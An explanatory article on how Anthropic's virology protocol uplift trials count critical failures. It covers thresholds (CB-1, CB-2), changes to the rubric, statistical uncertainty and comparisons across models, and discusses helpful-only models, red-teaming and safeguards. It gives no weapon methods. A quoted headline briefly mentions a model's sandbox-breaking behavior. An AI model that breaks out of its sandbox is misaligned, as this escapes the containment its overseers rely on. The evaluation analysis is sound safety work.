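# Critical failure counts in biological-misuse tests of frontier AI models

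## What do biological-misuse tests of an AI model measure?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use biological-misuse tests to estimate whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether the protections around the model would prevent this. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which today include Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. These are large language models, which respond to a user's typed question or task by writing an answer, a plan or computer code. Most results reach the public in a system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safety decisions.

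Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for paying particular attention to biology. The harm from a virus can spread far beyond the first target, and the materials for biological work have become cheaper and easier to obtain, so a lack of know-how now accounts for more of the difficulty an attacker faces. The essay describes the danger as low-probability but high-impact. It also notes that every safety framework the leading AI laboratories had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk. Much of the relevant knowledge is also used in medicine and ordinary research, so a developer cannot simply leave biology out of a model.

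### Capability and safeguards

The tests measure two separate things: the model's capability, meaning what it could do for a malicious user without safeguards, and how often the safeguards fail to block harmful help. Safeguards are everything meant to stop misuse, including the refusals developers train into the model, filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and rules on who gets access.

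Suppose a tester asks a model to find the mistakes in a plan for producing a dangerous virus. In a capability test, the tester gives this request to a helpful-only model, a version from which the developer has removed the trained refusals, and a specialist checks whether it found the mistakes. In a safeguards test, the tester gives the same request to the version customers receive and checks whether it provides harmful help. A refusal is the right result in the safeguards test, but in the capability test it would prevent the tester from learning what the model knows.

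Anthropic's newest top model underlies two products, Fable and Mythos, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is available to organisations that have applied for access, for instance to do biomedical research. Fable relies on classifiers, separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these classifiers block most biology research tasks, and that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, then answers instead. Findings about the underlying model's capability therefore apply to both products, but findings about Fable's safeguards do not apply to Mythos.

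Testing a version of the model that no customer can use is useful because safeguards can fail, and a thief could in principle steal the model and run it without them. To decide how strong its safeguards need to be, a developer has to know what the model can do without them. Anthropic gives trusted testers an unsafeguarded version to measure the model's maximum capabilities more accurately.

Testers use prompts, tools and computing budget to try to bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, but they may still fall short. For the automated tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company tried several snapshots (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score. Tests with human participants take longer, so Anthropic ran those on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot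 and used the automated scores to argue that its relevant abilities were comparable to the final model's. Three months later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledged that getting the most scientific help from a model remains difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. The published figures are best read as estimates of a model's maximum ability, which may be somewhat higher.

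### The main kinds of test

Automated tests are the cheapest way to measure capability. They give the model fixed questions or computer-based tasks and need no human user. Anthropic reported that on one set of virology questions that include images, specialists averaged 0.221 and Mythos Preview scored 0.574. Such a score measures knowledge, but not whether a person with the model would get further than a person without it.

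Expert red-teaming comes closer to that. For Mythos Preview, more than a dozen specialists worked through threat scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). The median rating was 2, meaning specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. In safeguards tests, "red-teaming" has a different meaning. The red-teamers play attackers and try to get harmful help out of the protected model.

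An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model than with a comparison resource, such as the internet alone. In trials Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants who used Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group. A 2023 experiment of similar design had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without language models. Both studies assessed only written plans, and Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies for real-world outcomes.

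In these trials, graders also count critical failures, which are errors or omissions in a written protocol, any one of which would make the whole laboratory procedure fail. The trial reported in April 2026 checked for 18 of them. The count measures a model's capability rather than its safeguards, and a lower count suggests a more capable model.

Safeguards tests measure how often a model or system gives harmful help that it should have withheld. Each such case is a safeguard failure, and the safeguard failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of harmful requests or attempts tested. Developers also check for over-refusal, which is the refusal of legitimate requests, because a model that refused every question about biology would have a failure rate of zero but would be useless to biologists. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra answered challenging requests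 more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless ones.

Capability and safeguard results can change independently from one model to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1 on the chemical and biological capability tests. On the safeguard tests, Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but its overall rate of harmless answers to single requests fell slightly, mainly because of questions about illegal substances.

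### Anthropic's thresholds

Capability results inform decisions about how much protection a model needs. Anthropic makes these decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy's terminology has changed over the period in which the company has published its virology trials. In 2025, Anthropic had to assign each model an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 and ASL-4 are sets of protections, and each was tied to a capability threshold. Version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, stopped using the levels as names for thresholds. System cards published since then use the terms CB-1 and CB-2, where CB stands for chemical and biological.

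| Threshold | Period | Who would get the help | What the model would have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability behind ASL-3 | 2025 | People with a basic background in science or engineering | Meaningful help in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| CBRN-4, the capability behind ASL-4 | 2025 | A state's second-tier bioweapons programme | Enough uplift to match the sophistication and success of a first-tier programme |
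| CB-1 | Since 2026 | Individuals or groups with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining, and using, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| CB-2, first wording | Early 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significant help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
| CB-2, current wording | Since version 3.3 of the policy | A well-resourced team | A working substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit |

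CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 condition, but the definition of CB-2 has been less settled. It originally depended on "significant help", and Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, since they raise the general productivity of anyone who uses them. The company said it meant a much larger step, like having a world-leading expert constantly on call, and would probably revise the text, which it did in version 3.3. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that Anthropic describes the new text as a clarification and not a substantive revision. The April card supports that description, because Anthropic had already used the stricter standard there to judge Mythos Preview. The change still matters to outside readers because, under the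 current wording, a model can speed up an expert team considerably and remain below CB-2 as long as the team still needs a specialist.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Developers cannot test directly whether a model would enable an attack, so they must infer this from easier tasks. A rule-out test is a task that any model at the threshold ought to manage. If the model fails, the developer can conclude that it is still some way below the threshold. If it passes, the developer loses one argument that the model is safe but has not shown that it is dangerous. A rule-in test is so close to the real danger that passing it would show that the model has crossed the threshold, but failing it would not show that the model is below the threshold.

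Most biological tests in 2025 were designed to rule out dangerous capabilities, but models became too capable for the tests to do this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because, it said, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training, though it had not established that the model would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the same difficulty at the next threshold, CBRN-4. The company judged that Opus 4.5 did not cross this threshold, since protocols written with its help still contained errors that made them unworkable, but it called the rule-out less clear than it would like. Part of the uncertainty arose because Anthropic has limited access to restricted information about state weapons programmes, and so only a partial understanding of which abilities would help one.

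The 2026 cards use the two terms less and instead set "benchmarks of notable capability", based on much the same reasoning. Mythos Preview passed the benchmarks on the virology questions and on two long virology tasks, so those tests could no longer serve as evidence against CB-1. For CB-2, Anthropic had decided to treat the red-teaming as a meaningful signal if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the top rating of 4. No expert gave that rating. In another test, the model had to design genetic sequences from a small set of measurements, which Anthropic describes as a necessary but insufficient sign of the ability to design novel sequences for harmful ends. On average, the model beat three quarters of the human specialists who had taken the test, but not the best of them.

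The case of Claude Opus 5 shows how much these decisions still depend on judgement. Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, with no uplift trial or expert red-teaming, reasoning that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos 5. Yet its automated scores were similar to those of Mythos 5 and sometimes better. As evidence that Opus 5 was nevertheless the weaker model, Anthropic cited a small experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins for a benign target. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Of two runs with Opus 5, one delivered 17 and the other none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work. This is a plausible reason to distrust the automated scores, but it rests on only three runs in total.

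### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and says that none has reached CB-2. It classified Claude Opus 5.5 this way in September 2026. Its Transparency Hub also lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, as having CB-1 capabilities. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and pointed out how much that decision depended on tests with human participants, which Opus 5 had not undergone.

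Anthropic again found that its model, Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, did not cross CB-2. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoting the evidence from the system card. In one exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce what participants had submitted, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. He complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed the verdict.

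OpenAI classifies its models under its own framework, which has no exact counterpart to the CB labels. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new red-teaming exercise for GPT-6.2 Astra, which also dates from November 2026. Two experts in pandemic science questioned a "railfree" model, apparently OpenAI's name for a helpful-only one, and found it weak at combining known biology into novel threats. Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project, spanning several weeks of work on harmless organisms, the model could carry out alone. OpenAI stated that it did not yet have even an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

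## What is a critical failure, and how is it counted?

A critical failure is an error or omission that would by itself ruin a whole laboratory procedure. Anthropic counts these failures in its virology protocol uplift trial, including the version it reported in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

### The trial step by step

Anthropic gave the task to biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in biological weapons or biodefence. Each had to write one protocol for a complete laboratory procedure to produce a particular virus, and nobody carried out the procedure. The virus is difficult to work with, but scientists have already published the method, so the participants did not have to invent anything. Anthropic chose a task it considers representative of the highly specialised knowledge needed to work with catastrophic biological agents.

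Participants had 16 working hours within three days. Twelve used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview with search and research tools, ten used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, with a wider set of tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, close to the 4.3 average for the people who used the model. If the model had done far better alone, the results from the human participants would have understated its ability.

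Graders assessed each protocol against a 96-point rubric. The rubric also contains 18 critical-failure gates, which are pass-or-fail checks for fatal errors. A protocol's critical failure count is the number of gates it fails.

### Why gates are separate from points

When points are added up, a strong answer in one part of a protocol can compensate for a weak one elsewhere. But later stages of a laboratory procedure depend on earlier ones, so a single error can make the whole procedure fail. For example, a bread recipe that described the flour, the kneading and the oven perfectly but left out the yeast might score 90% if graded part by part, but the loaf would not rise. The gates record this kind of error, which a total score can hide.

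In a trial reported in Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, participants who used the model earned an average of 0.668 of the available points, but their protocols contained an average of 5.8 critical failures. A typical protocol therefore earned about two thirds of the points despite having several errors that would each probably have ruined it.

Three months later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised the same group's figures to a score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures. It gave no reason for the change in its description of the trial. The revision lowered the score but also slightly lowered the number of critical failures, which is possible only because the rubric measures the two separately. In another example from the same card, the groups that used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same average score, 0.50 and 0.52, but had 8.4 and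 6.6 critical failures per protocol, respectively.

### From a count to a rate

The published figure is a mean. Anthropic adds up the critical failures in all of a group's protocols and divides by the number of protocols. For the twelve people who used Mythos Preview, a mean of 4.3 implies about 52 failures in total. Dividing the mean by the number of gates turns it into a rate:

4.3 ÷ 18 = 0.24, or 24%

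The 24% figure is the average share of gates that a protocol failed, not the share of protocols that failed. Even the best of the twelve protocols had two critical failures, so by the rubric's standard none of them would have worked.

Anthropic decided to treat the result as a sign of notable capability if the group using the model had a mean critical failure count below 1.8 out of 18, or 10%. It chose such a strict threshold because the method is already public. Mythos Preview's mean was 4.3, more than twice the threshold, so it did not qualify.

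The 1.8 mark applies only to the group with the model, so it reflects how good that group's protocols are, not how much the model improved them. A very skilled group could in principle get below 1.8 with little help from the model. Measuring uplift still requires a comparison with the group that had only the internet, and in this trial the group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols.

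### How many protocols would be free of critical failures?

For someone who wanted to use a protocol, the average number of fatal errors matters less than the chance of having none. The mean alone does not determine this chance, but a simple calculation gives a first estimate. Suppose that every gate is equally hard and that missing one gate has no effect on the chance of missing another. The chance of passing all 18 is then the chance of passing one, multiplied by itself 18 times:

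Share of protocols with no critical failure = (1 − miss rate)^18

With a miss rate of 24%, the chance that a protocol has no critical failures is 0.76^18, or about 0.7% (about one protocol in 140). With a miss rate of 10%, the chance is 0.9^18, or about 15% (about one in seven).

| Mean count out of 18 | Miss rate | Share with no critical failure, if gates are independent | What the count represents |
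|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 25% | 0.6% | Anthropic's mark in November 2025 |
| 4.3 | 24% | 0.7% | The group using Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| 2.15 | 12% | 10% | Half of the Mythos Preview count |
| 1.8 | 10% | 15% | Anthropic's mark since February 2026 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 50% | Illustration only |

On these assumptions, halving the count from 4.3 would make error-free protocols about 14 times as common. The mean could fall through several generations of models while almost every protocol remained unusable, and then a further drop of the same size would have a much larger effect. Even at the 1.8 mark, about 85% of protocols would still contain a fatal error, so most people in a group that reached it would fail. The mark is best understood as a warning that usable protocols are no longer very rare.

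The independence assumption is doubtful and could be wrong in either direction. Some participants are more careful or better informed than others, and someone who misunderstands the procedure early on is likely to make related mistakes later. Both effects would concentrate errors in the weaker protocols and leave more protocols with none. In the most extreme case, 24% of participants would miss all 18 gates and the others would miss none. The mean would still be 4.3, but 76% of the protocols would have no critical failures.

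Gates probably also differ in difficulty, which has the opposite effect. If every participant missed the same four gates and hardly any others, the mean would again be a little over four, but no protocol would be error-free. This could happen if participants used the same model, because many of those who relied on it would repeat any mistake it consistently made. The next generation of the model might correct a few such mistakes and take a group from no error-free protocols to a majority of them, and the earlier model's count would have been a poor predictor of the change.

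The few details that Anthropic published fit this second pattern somewhat better. All but two of the participants' protocols had at least four critical failures, and because the mean was 4.3, most of those must have had four or five. If the gates were independent and equally hard, about four of the twelve protocols would have had three or fewer. The five protocols that the model wrote alone also had similar counts, from three to five. With so few protocols, this clustering could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to treat 0.7% as a forecast.

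### Where the measure came from

Anthropic was already recording critical failures in its May 2025 trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which it reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It hired participants through the contracting firms SepalAI and Mercor and put them in groups of eight to ten. It described them as novices, whereas the later protocol trials used people with PhD-level training. The consulting firm Deloitte provided the graders.

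The main result of that trial was the ratio of the average score of the group with the model to that of the group with only the internet. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% (a ratio of 1.70) and the Opus 4 group 63% (a ratio of 2.53). Although 2.53 is below 2.8, Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections.

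This trial did not score critical failures separately. Anthropic noted that every participant had at least one. Four months later, in its essay on biological risk, it added that plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than plans written with the internet alone.

The highest possible ratio depends on how well the comparison group does. That group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone else would have produced a ratio of only 4, and no model could have reached the upper threshold of 5. A count of critical failures avoids this problem because a fixed threshold can be reached however well the comparison group performs.

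Few other developers were running trials of this kind at the time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a comparison of seven companies. It listed Anthropic's acquisition-plan trial but no human uplift trial for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting the count out of 18, in a new protocol trial. Deloitte had designed the trial and its rubric. Anthropic set two thresholds in advance and said that reaching either would be an important signal of increasing capability. The first was an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, and the second was a mean below 4.5 critical failures, or 25% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first, with a ratio of 1.97, and missed the second by a wider margin. Anthropic described both thresholds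 as highly conservative, meaning that they were set to give early warning, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. It said that it might change them.

In the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, Anthropic lowered the threshold from 4.5 to 1.8 critical failures after what it called further analysis and expert consultation. It argued that the new figure better represents the obstacles people face when they try to carry out a complex protocol in a real laboratory. The card no longer listed a threshold for the ratio of scores.

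Two months after this change, the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which is below the old mark and well above the new one. Anthropic would have had to report an important signal of increasing capability under the November 2025 rule, but under the February 2026 rule it could report that the model had not reached the mark.

Anthropic probably did not move the mark to produce this outcome. It had announced in November that a change was possible, and it published the new mark before giving its staff general access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The change also did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose count of 6.6 missed both marks. The calculation above supports a stricter mark too, since a group at 4.5 would produce almost no error-free protocols. But the old mark gave an early warning that models were improving, while the new one is much closer to the point at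 which some protocols might work. Someone who wants the early warning can still compare each new count with 4.5.

The trial's role also changed. In the cards of November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic used it to help rule out that a model had crossed the CBRN-4 threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic listed the same kind of trial under known biological weapons, the subject of CB-1. Anthropic had earlier written that a single failure would likely make the procedure fail, but now wrote that each failure would guarantee it. There were still 18 gates, but Anthropic did not state whether they were the same ones. Deloitte had already updated its rubric for the acquisition-plan trial once, and used the new version to recalculate an older model's result.

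### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic has not published the gates, presumably because a list of the errors that ruin the procedure would help someone avoid them. But without the list, outside readers cannot check whether each gate catches a fatal error, whether two gates sometimes penalise the same mistake, or whether some fatal errors have no gate, in which case a protocol could have a count of zero and still fail.

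The published results also leave out how often participants missed each gate. Anthropic could release these numbers under neutral labels, without revealing what any gate checks. They would show whether a few gates account for most of the failures, and so how close a group is to producing protocols with no failures.

The critical failure count depends heavily on the grading, but Anthropic does not report how many people graded each protocol, whether they knew which group had written it, or how often two graders agreed. It does report that several outside experts independently evaluated each submission in another trial in the same card, in which biologists wrote scenarios for catastrophic attacks.

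Agreement between graders matters because a small error rate can have a large effect near the threshold. If graders wrongly failed a protocol at 5% of the gates it should pass, a flawless protocol would receive an average of 0.9 critical failures, half of the 1.8 that Anthropic allows. Graders who overlooked real errors would lower the count. In a different test, outside experts marked answers to 33 questions about biological weapons by hand, using a rubric for each question, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable because of the human grading. Grading in the protocol trial may well be more consistent, but Anthropic has given no figures that would show this.

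An outside assessor could check much of this without making the gates public. In its review of the risk decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities. MCNAIR proposed giving an outside group all the non-public data behind such a decision, answering its follow-up questions, and letting it publish its conclusions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had recently done something similar for one of Anthropic's wider risk reports. For the protocol trial, such a group could read the gates, regrade a sample of the protocols and report how closely its counts matched the original ones.

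## How have the counts changed from model to model?

The mean number of critical failures per protocol has more than halved across the models for which Anthropic has published it, from 9.57 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. But it rose by one between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, before dropping by more than two with Mythos Preview. The test groups were small and did not all work under the same conditions, so some of these changes may have little to do with the models.

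The three earliest counts come from Anthropic's November 2025 card for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 count dates from February 2026, when Anthropic also revised the Opus 4.5 figure from 5.8 to 5.6. In April 2026, Anthropic added a count for Mythos Preview and gave the group sizes for the three newest models.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Days allowed | Mean critical failures | Best protocol | Internet-only comparison group |
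|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | Not stated | 9.57 | Not stated | Size not stated |
| People with Opus 4 | Not stated | 2 | 8.36 | Not stated | Size not stated |
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 | Not stated | 11 people |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 | 2 failures | 6 people |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 | 2 failures | The same 6 people |
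| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | Does not apply | 4.0 | 3 failures | The same 6 people |

Anthropic does not give a mean count for any internet-only group in the text of these cards. Readers can therefore compare the groups that had a model across trials, but they cannot work out how much each model reduced the number of critical failures.

Anthropic also doesn't report the group sizes for Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, but these groups were probably small too. If every protocol has a whole number of failures and neither group had more than 20 people, the reported mean of 8.36 is possible only with 11 or 14 protocols, and the mean of 9.57 only with 7 or 14.

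### How comparable are the groups?

The most obvious difference is time. People with Opus 4 had two days to finish, people with Opus 4.5 had four, and the two later groups had three. In the April card, Anthropic adds that all participants had 16 hours for the task. The Opus 4.5 group could therefore spread the same hours over one more day than the later groups, which might help someone notice a mistake but is a smaller advantage than eight more working hours. Anthropic does not state whether the Opus 4 group also had 16 hours.

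Figures in the Opus 4.5 card give a rough idea of how much such differences matter. Anthropic reports that people with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 of the available points, 1.97 times as much as the internet-only group in the same trial, and that people with Opus 4 scored 0.498, 1.82 times as much as the internet-only group in theirs. Dividing each score by its ratio gives about 0.34 for the first internet-only group, which had four days, and 0.27 for the second, which had two. Neither group had a model, so the gap of about 0.07 must come from the extra time, the particular people or the grading. Anthropic attributes it to the extra time.

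The gap between the groups with a model was 0.17. If the better conditions helped everyone equally, they account for nearly 40% of the apparent improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. Critical failures can't be corrected in the same way because the internet-only means are missing, but their drop from 8.4 to 5.6 probably also overstates the difference between the two models.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are easier to compare, since both groups had three days and Anthropic compared both with the same six people. But the two groups almost certainly did not work at the same time. Anthropic had published the Opus 4.6 result by 6 February and first gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic also does not say in its description of the trial that it assigned people to the two models at random. If the later recruits were better virologists or had more practice with AI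 models, their count would be lower whichever model they used.

Anthropic used helpful-only versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 in its uplift trials. This matters for comparing the counts because an ordinary version's refusals could have raised a group's count. In the April card, Anthropic labels the Mythos Preview group as helpful-only but not the Opus 4.6 group, though it states in the Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 cards that those trials also used helpful-only versions. All three versions came from earlier snapshots, so the counts describe models slightly older than the finished ones.

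### Could the differences be due to chance?

Anthropic calls the protocols written with Mythos Preview significantly better than those of the internet-only group, but only better on average than those written with Opus 4.6. The difference in wording matters because in a group of ten or twelve, one or two unusually good or bad protocols can noticeably change the mean.

How far the means could move by chance depends on the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual protocols scatter around their group's mean. Anthropic does not give it in the text, so any estimate of the uncertainty has to assume a value. For a group of ten and a group of twelve with the same SD, the usual 95% margin of error on the gap between their means is:

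Margin = 2.09 × SD × √(1/10 + 1/12) ≈ 0.89 × SD

The gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is 6.6 − 4.3 = 2.3 failures. With an assumed SD of 2, the margin of error is 1.8 and the interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 4.1. With an SD of 3, the margin is 2.7 and the interval runs from −0.4 to 5.0, so the data would be compatible with no difference between the models. The interval starts to include zero at an SD of about 2.6.

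The table applies the same method to the three newest models. A positive number means that the newer model's group had fewer critical failures.

| Comparison | Change in the mean | 95% interval if the SD is 2 (assumed) | 95% interval if the SD is 3 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.9 | −3.8 to 1.8 |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 2.3 | 0.5 to 4.1 | −0.4 to 5.0 |
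| Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 1.3 | −0.5 to 3.1 | −1.4 to 4.0 |

Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 if all 18 gates were equally hard and independent. Differences in skill between participants would raise it, and differences in difficulty between gates would lower it.

The few published details also put limits on the SDs. In the Mythos Preview group, the best protocol had two failures and only one other had fewer than four. Since the mean was 4.3, few protocols can have been much worse than average, and the SD must lie between about 1 and 2.5. In the Opus 4.6 group, the mean was 6.6 and one protocol had two failures, so the SD must be at least 1.6, but nothing published sets a useful upper limit. Whether the improvement could be chance therefore depends mainly on how much results varied among the people with Opus 4.6. It could be if their SD was above roughly 3.

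The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The interval from 0.5 to 4.1 includes both a barely noticeable change and the removal of most of the failures that people with Opus 4.6 made. It accounts only for chance in who took part and how well they did, not for systematic differences between the groups, such as stricter grading in one.

The rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is much weaker evidence of a change. Even with the smallest spread that the published figures allow, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Other tests also showed little difference between the two models. On the virology questions with images, Anthropic reports scores of 0.477 for Opus 4.5 and 0.483 for Opus 4.6. On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower on one and about the same on the other. In a separate trial, molecular biologists designed new laboratory workflows,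 and Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between people using the two models.

The simplest explanation is that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were about equally useful for this task and their counts differ only because the measurements are imprecise. If so, it makes sense to combine them. The twenty protocols average 6.1 critical failures, 1.8 more than the Mythos Preview group. With an assumed SD of 2, the interval around that difference runs from 0.3 to 3.3. The 1.8 difference is a fairer estimate of progress than the 2.3 difference from Opus 4.6 alone, which starts from the higher of two similar results. However, the combined group mixes people who had four days with people who had three.

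Among the older models, the change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 is less likely to be due to chance. Its range of uncertainty stays just above zero even with an SD of 3, if 11 people used Opus 4. The bigger problem with this comparison is that the time allowed doubled.

Much larger groups would settle most of these questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one critical failure, a trial would need about 63 people in each group if the standard deviation were 2, and about 140 if it were 3. Each participant would need PhD-level training in biology and 16 free hours, and specialists would have to grade every protocol. Groups of ten or twelve can detect only large differences. When the count changes by about one failure between two models, as it did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, it is reasonable to treat the result as no change until other tests show a change in the same direction.

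### Runs without a human participant

Anthropic reports that the five protocols Mythos Preview wrote alone scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the people who used the same model. In a group of twelve, the weakest protocol was about as good as the middle participant's, and the best scored higher than ten of the twelve.

On average, the biologists therefore added little to what the model could write without them. The best two outscored every run, so some people evidently got more out of the model than it produced by itself. The small average difference could also mean that the extra tools in the runs made up for the missing human. Five runs under one set of conditions cannot show which explanation is right.

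Such runs have some clear advantages over human trials for tracking progress. Anthropic could repeat them dozens of times at a modest cost, give every model the same tools and time limit, and run older models again whenever it changed the rubric. Differences between recruits and in the number of days allowed would no longer affect the results. Specialists would still have to spend time on grading.

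But Anthropic reported no runs of this kind for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, so there is nothing to compare the 4.0 with. The runs also cannot measure uplift, which depends partly on whether a person notices the model's mistakes.

### After Mythos Preview

Anthropic does not repeat the trial for every model. In its card for Opus 5, Anthropic explains that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the capability frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. It already did this in 2025. The *Claude 4 1 System Card* describes Claude Opus 4.1 as an incremental improvement on Opus 4 and reports only automated tests, so the series has no count for that model.

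Claude Opus 4.8 has no count for the same reason. Anthropic judged it weaker overall than Mythos Preview and ran only automated tests. On the virology questions with images, for example, Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 and Mythos Preview 0.574. Opus 5 also has no count for this reason.

The omission is harder to explain for Mythos 5. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. Anthropic ran other trials with human participants but not the virology protocol trial, and it does not explain why in its account of the tests.

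A likely reason is that the answer no longer affected any decision. By then the trial served as a test for CB-1, and Anthropic was already treating Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and applying the matching safeguards. The difficult question was whether the model had reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and a trial based on a published method could provide little evidence on that. Anthropic wrote in July that once the necessary safeguards are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that the company may then discuss the question in less detail.

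The human trials that Anthropic ran for Mythos 5 had quite different designs:

- Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, wrote scenarios for catastrophic attacks.
- Ten chemists worked separately on a chemical-weapons task, seven with the model and three with only the internet.
- Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease.

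None of these trials produced a number that could extend the series. Anthropic reports that testing found critical gaps in every attack scenario, but it does not say how many, and a gap in a scenario is not the same as a failed gate in a protocol.

The crop exercise still gives some reason to think that Mythos 5 would have done well in the old trial. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease beat all three pairs with one, on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs finished their plans in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI. But the model also showed the weaknesses that critical-failure gates are meant to detect. Experts who questioned it about threats found that it still made occasional errors that would be catastrophic if nobody caught them, and that it recovered poorly when they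 pointed out its errors.

Automated scores cannot fill the gap either. Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on both long virology tasks and on the questions with images, although an outside panel of red-teamers from Deloitte found it more capable overall. Anthropic attributes the lower scores on the long tasks to the model's writing style. Its answers were typically shorter than Claude Opus 4.7's and often skipped small steps that earn points under the rubric. In a protocol trial, an omission can count as a critical failure. Unless its users noticed the omissions and asked about them, a model that writes more briefly might therefore get a higher count than its predecessor even if it could supply the same information.

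## Does a falling count mean a safer model?

A falling critical failure count is evidence that a model has become more useful for a dangerous task, not that it has become safer. This gives the developer a reason to strengthen the safeguards, but the count does not show whether they have improved.

A drop in failures from 6.6 to 4.3 between two models in a biological-misuse test does not mean that the newer model resists misuse better. Readers could easily assume it does, because in most safety tests a failure is something the product did wrong. A child's car seat that fails fewer crash tests, for example, is safer.

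Critical failures are errors made by the person who wrote the protocol, who stands in for an attacker. A lower count means fewer errors that would keep the attacker's procedure from working.

Better safeguards could not have caused the fall either, because participants used a helpful-only model, which has no trained refusals. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they would have the same count, even though Fable 5's extra classifiers make it much harder for an attacker to get help.

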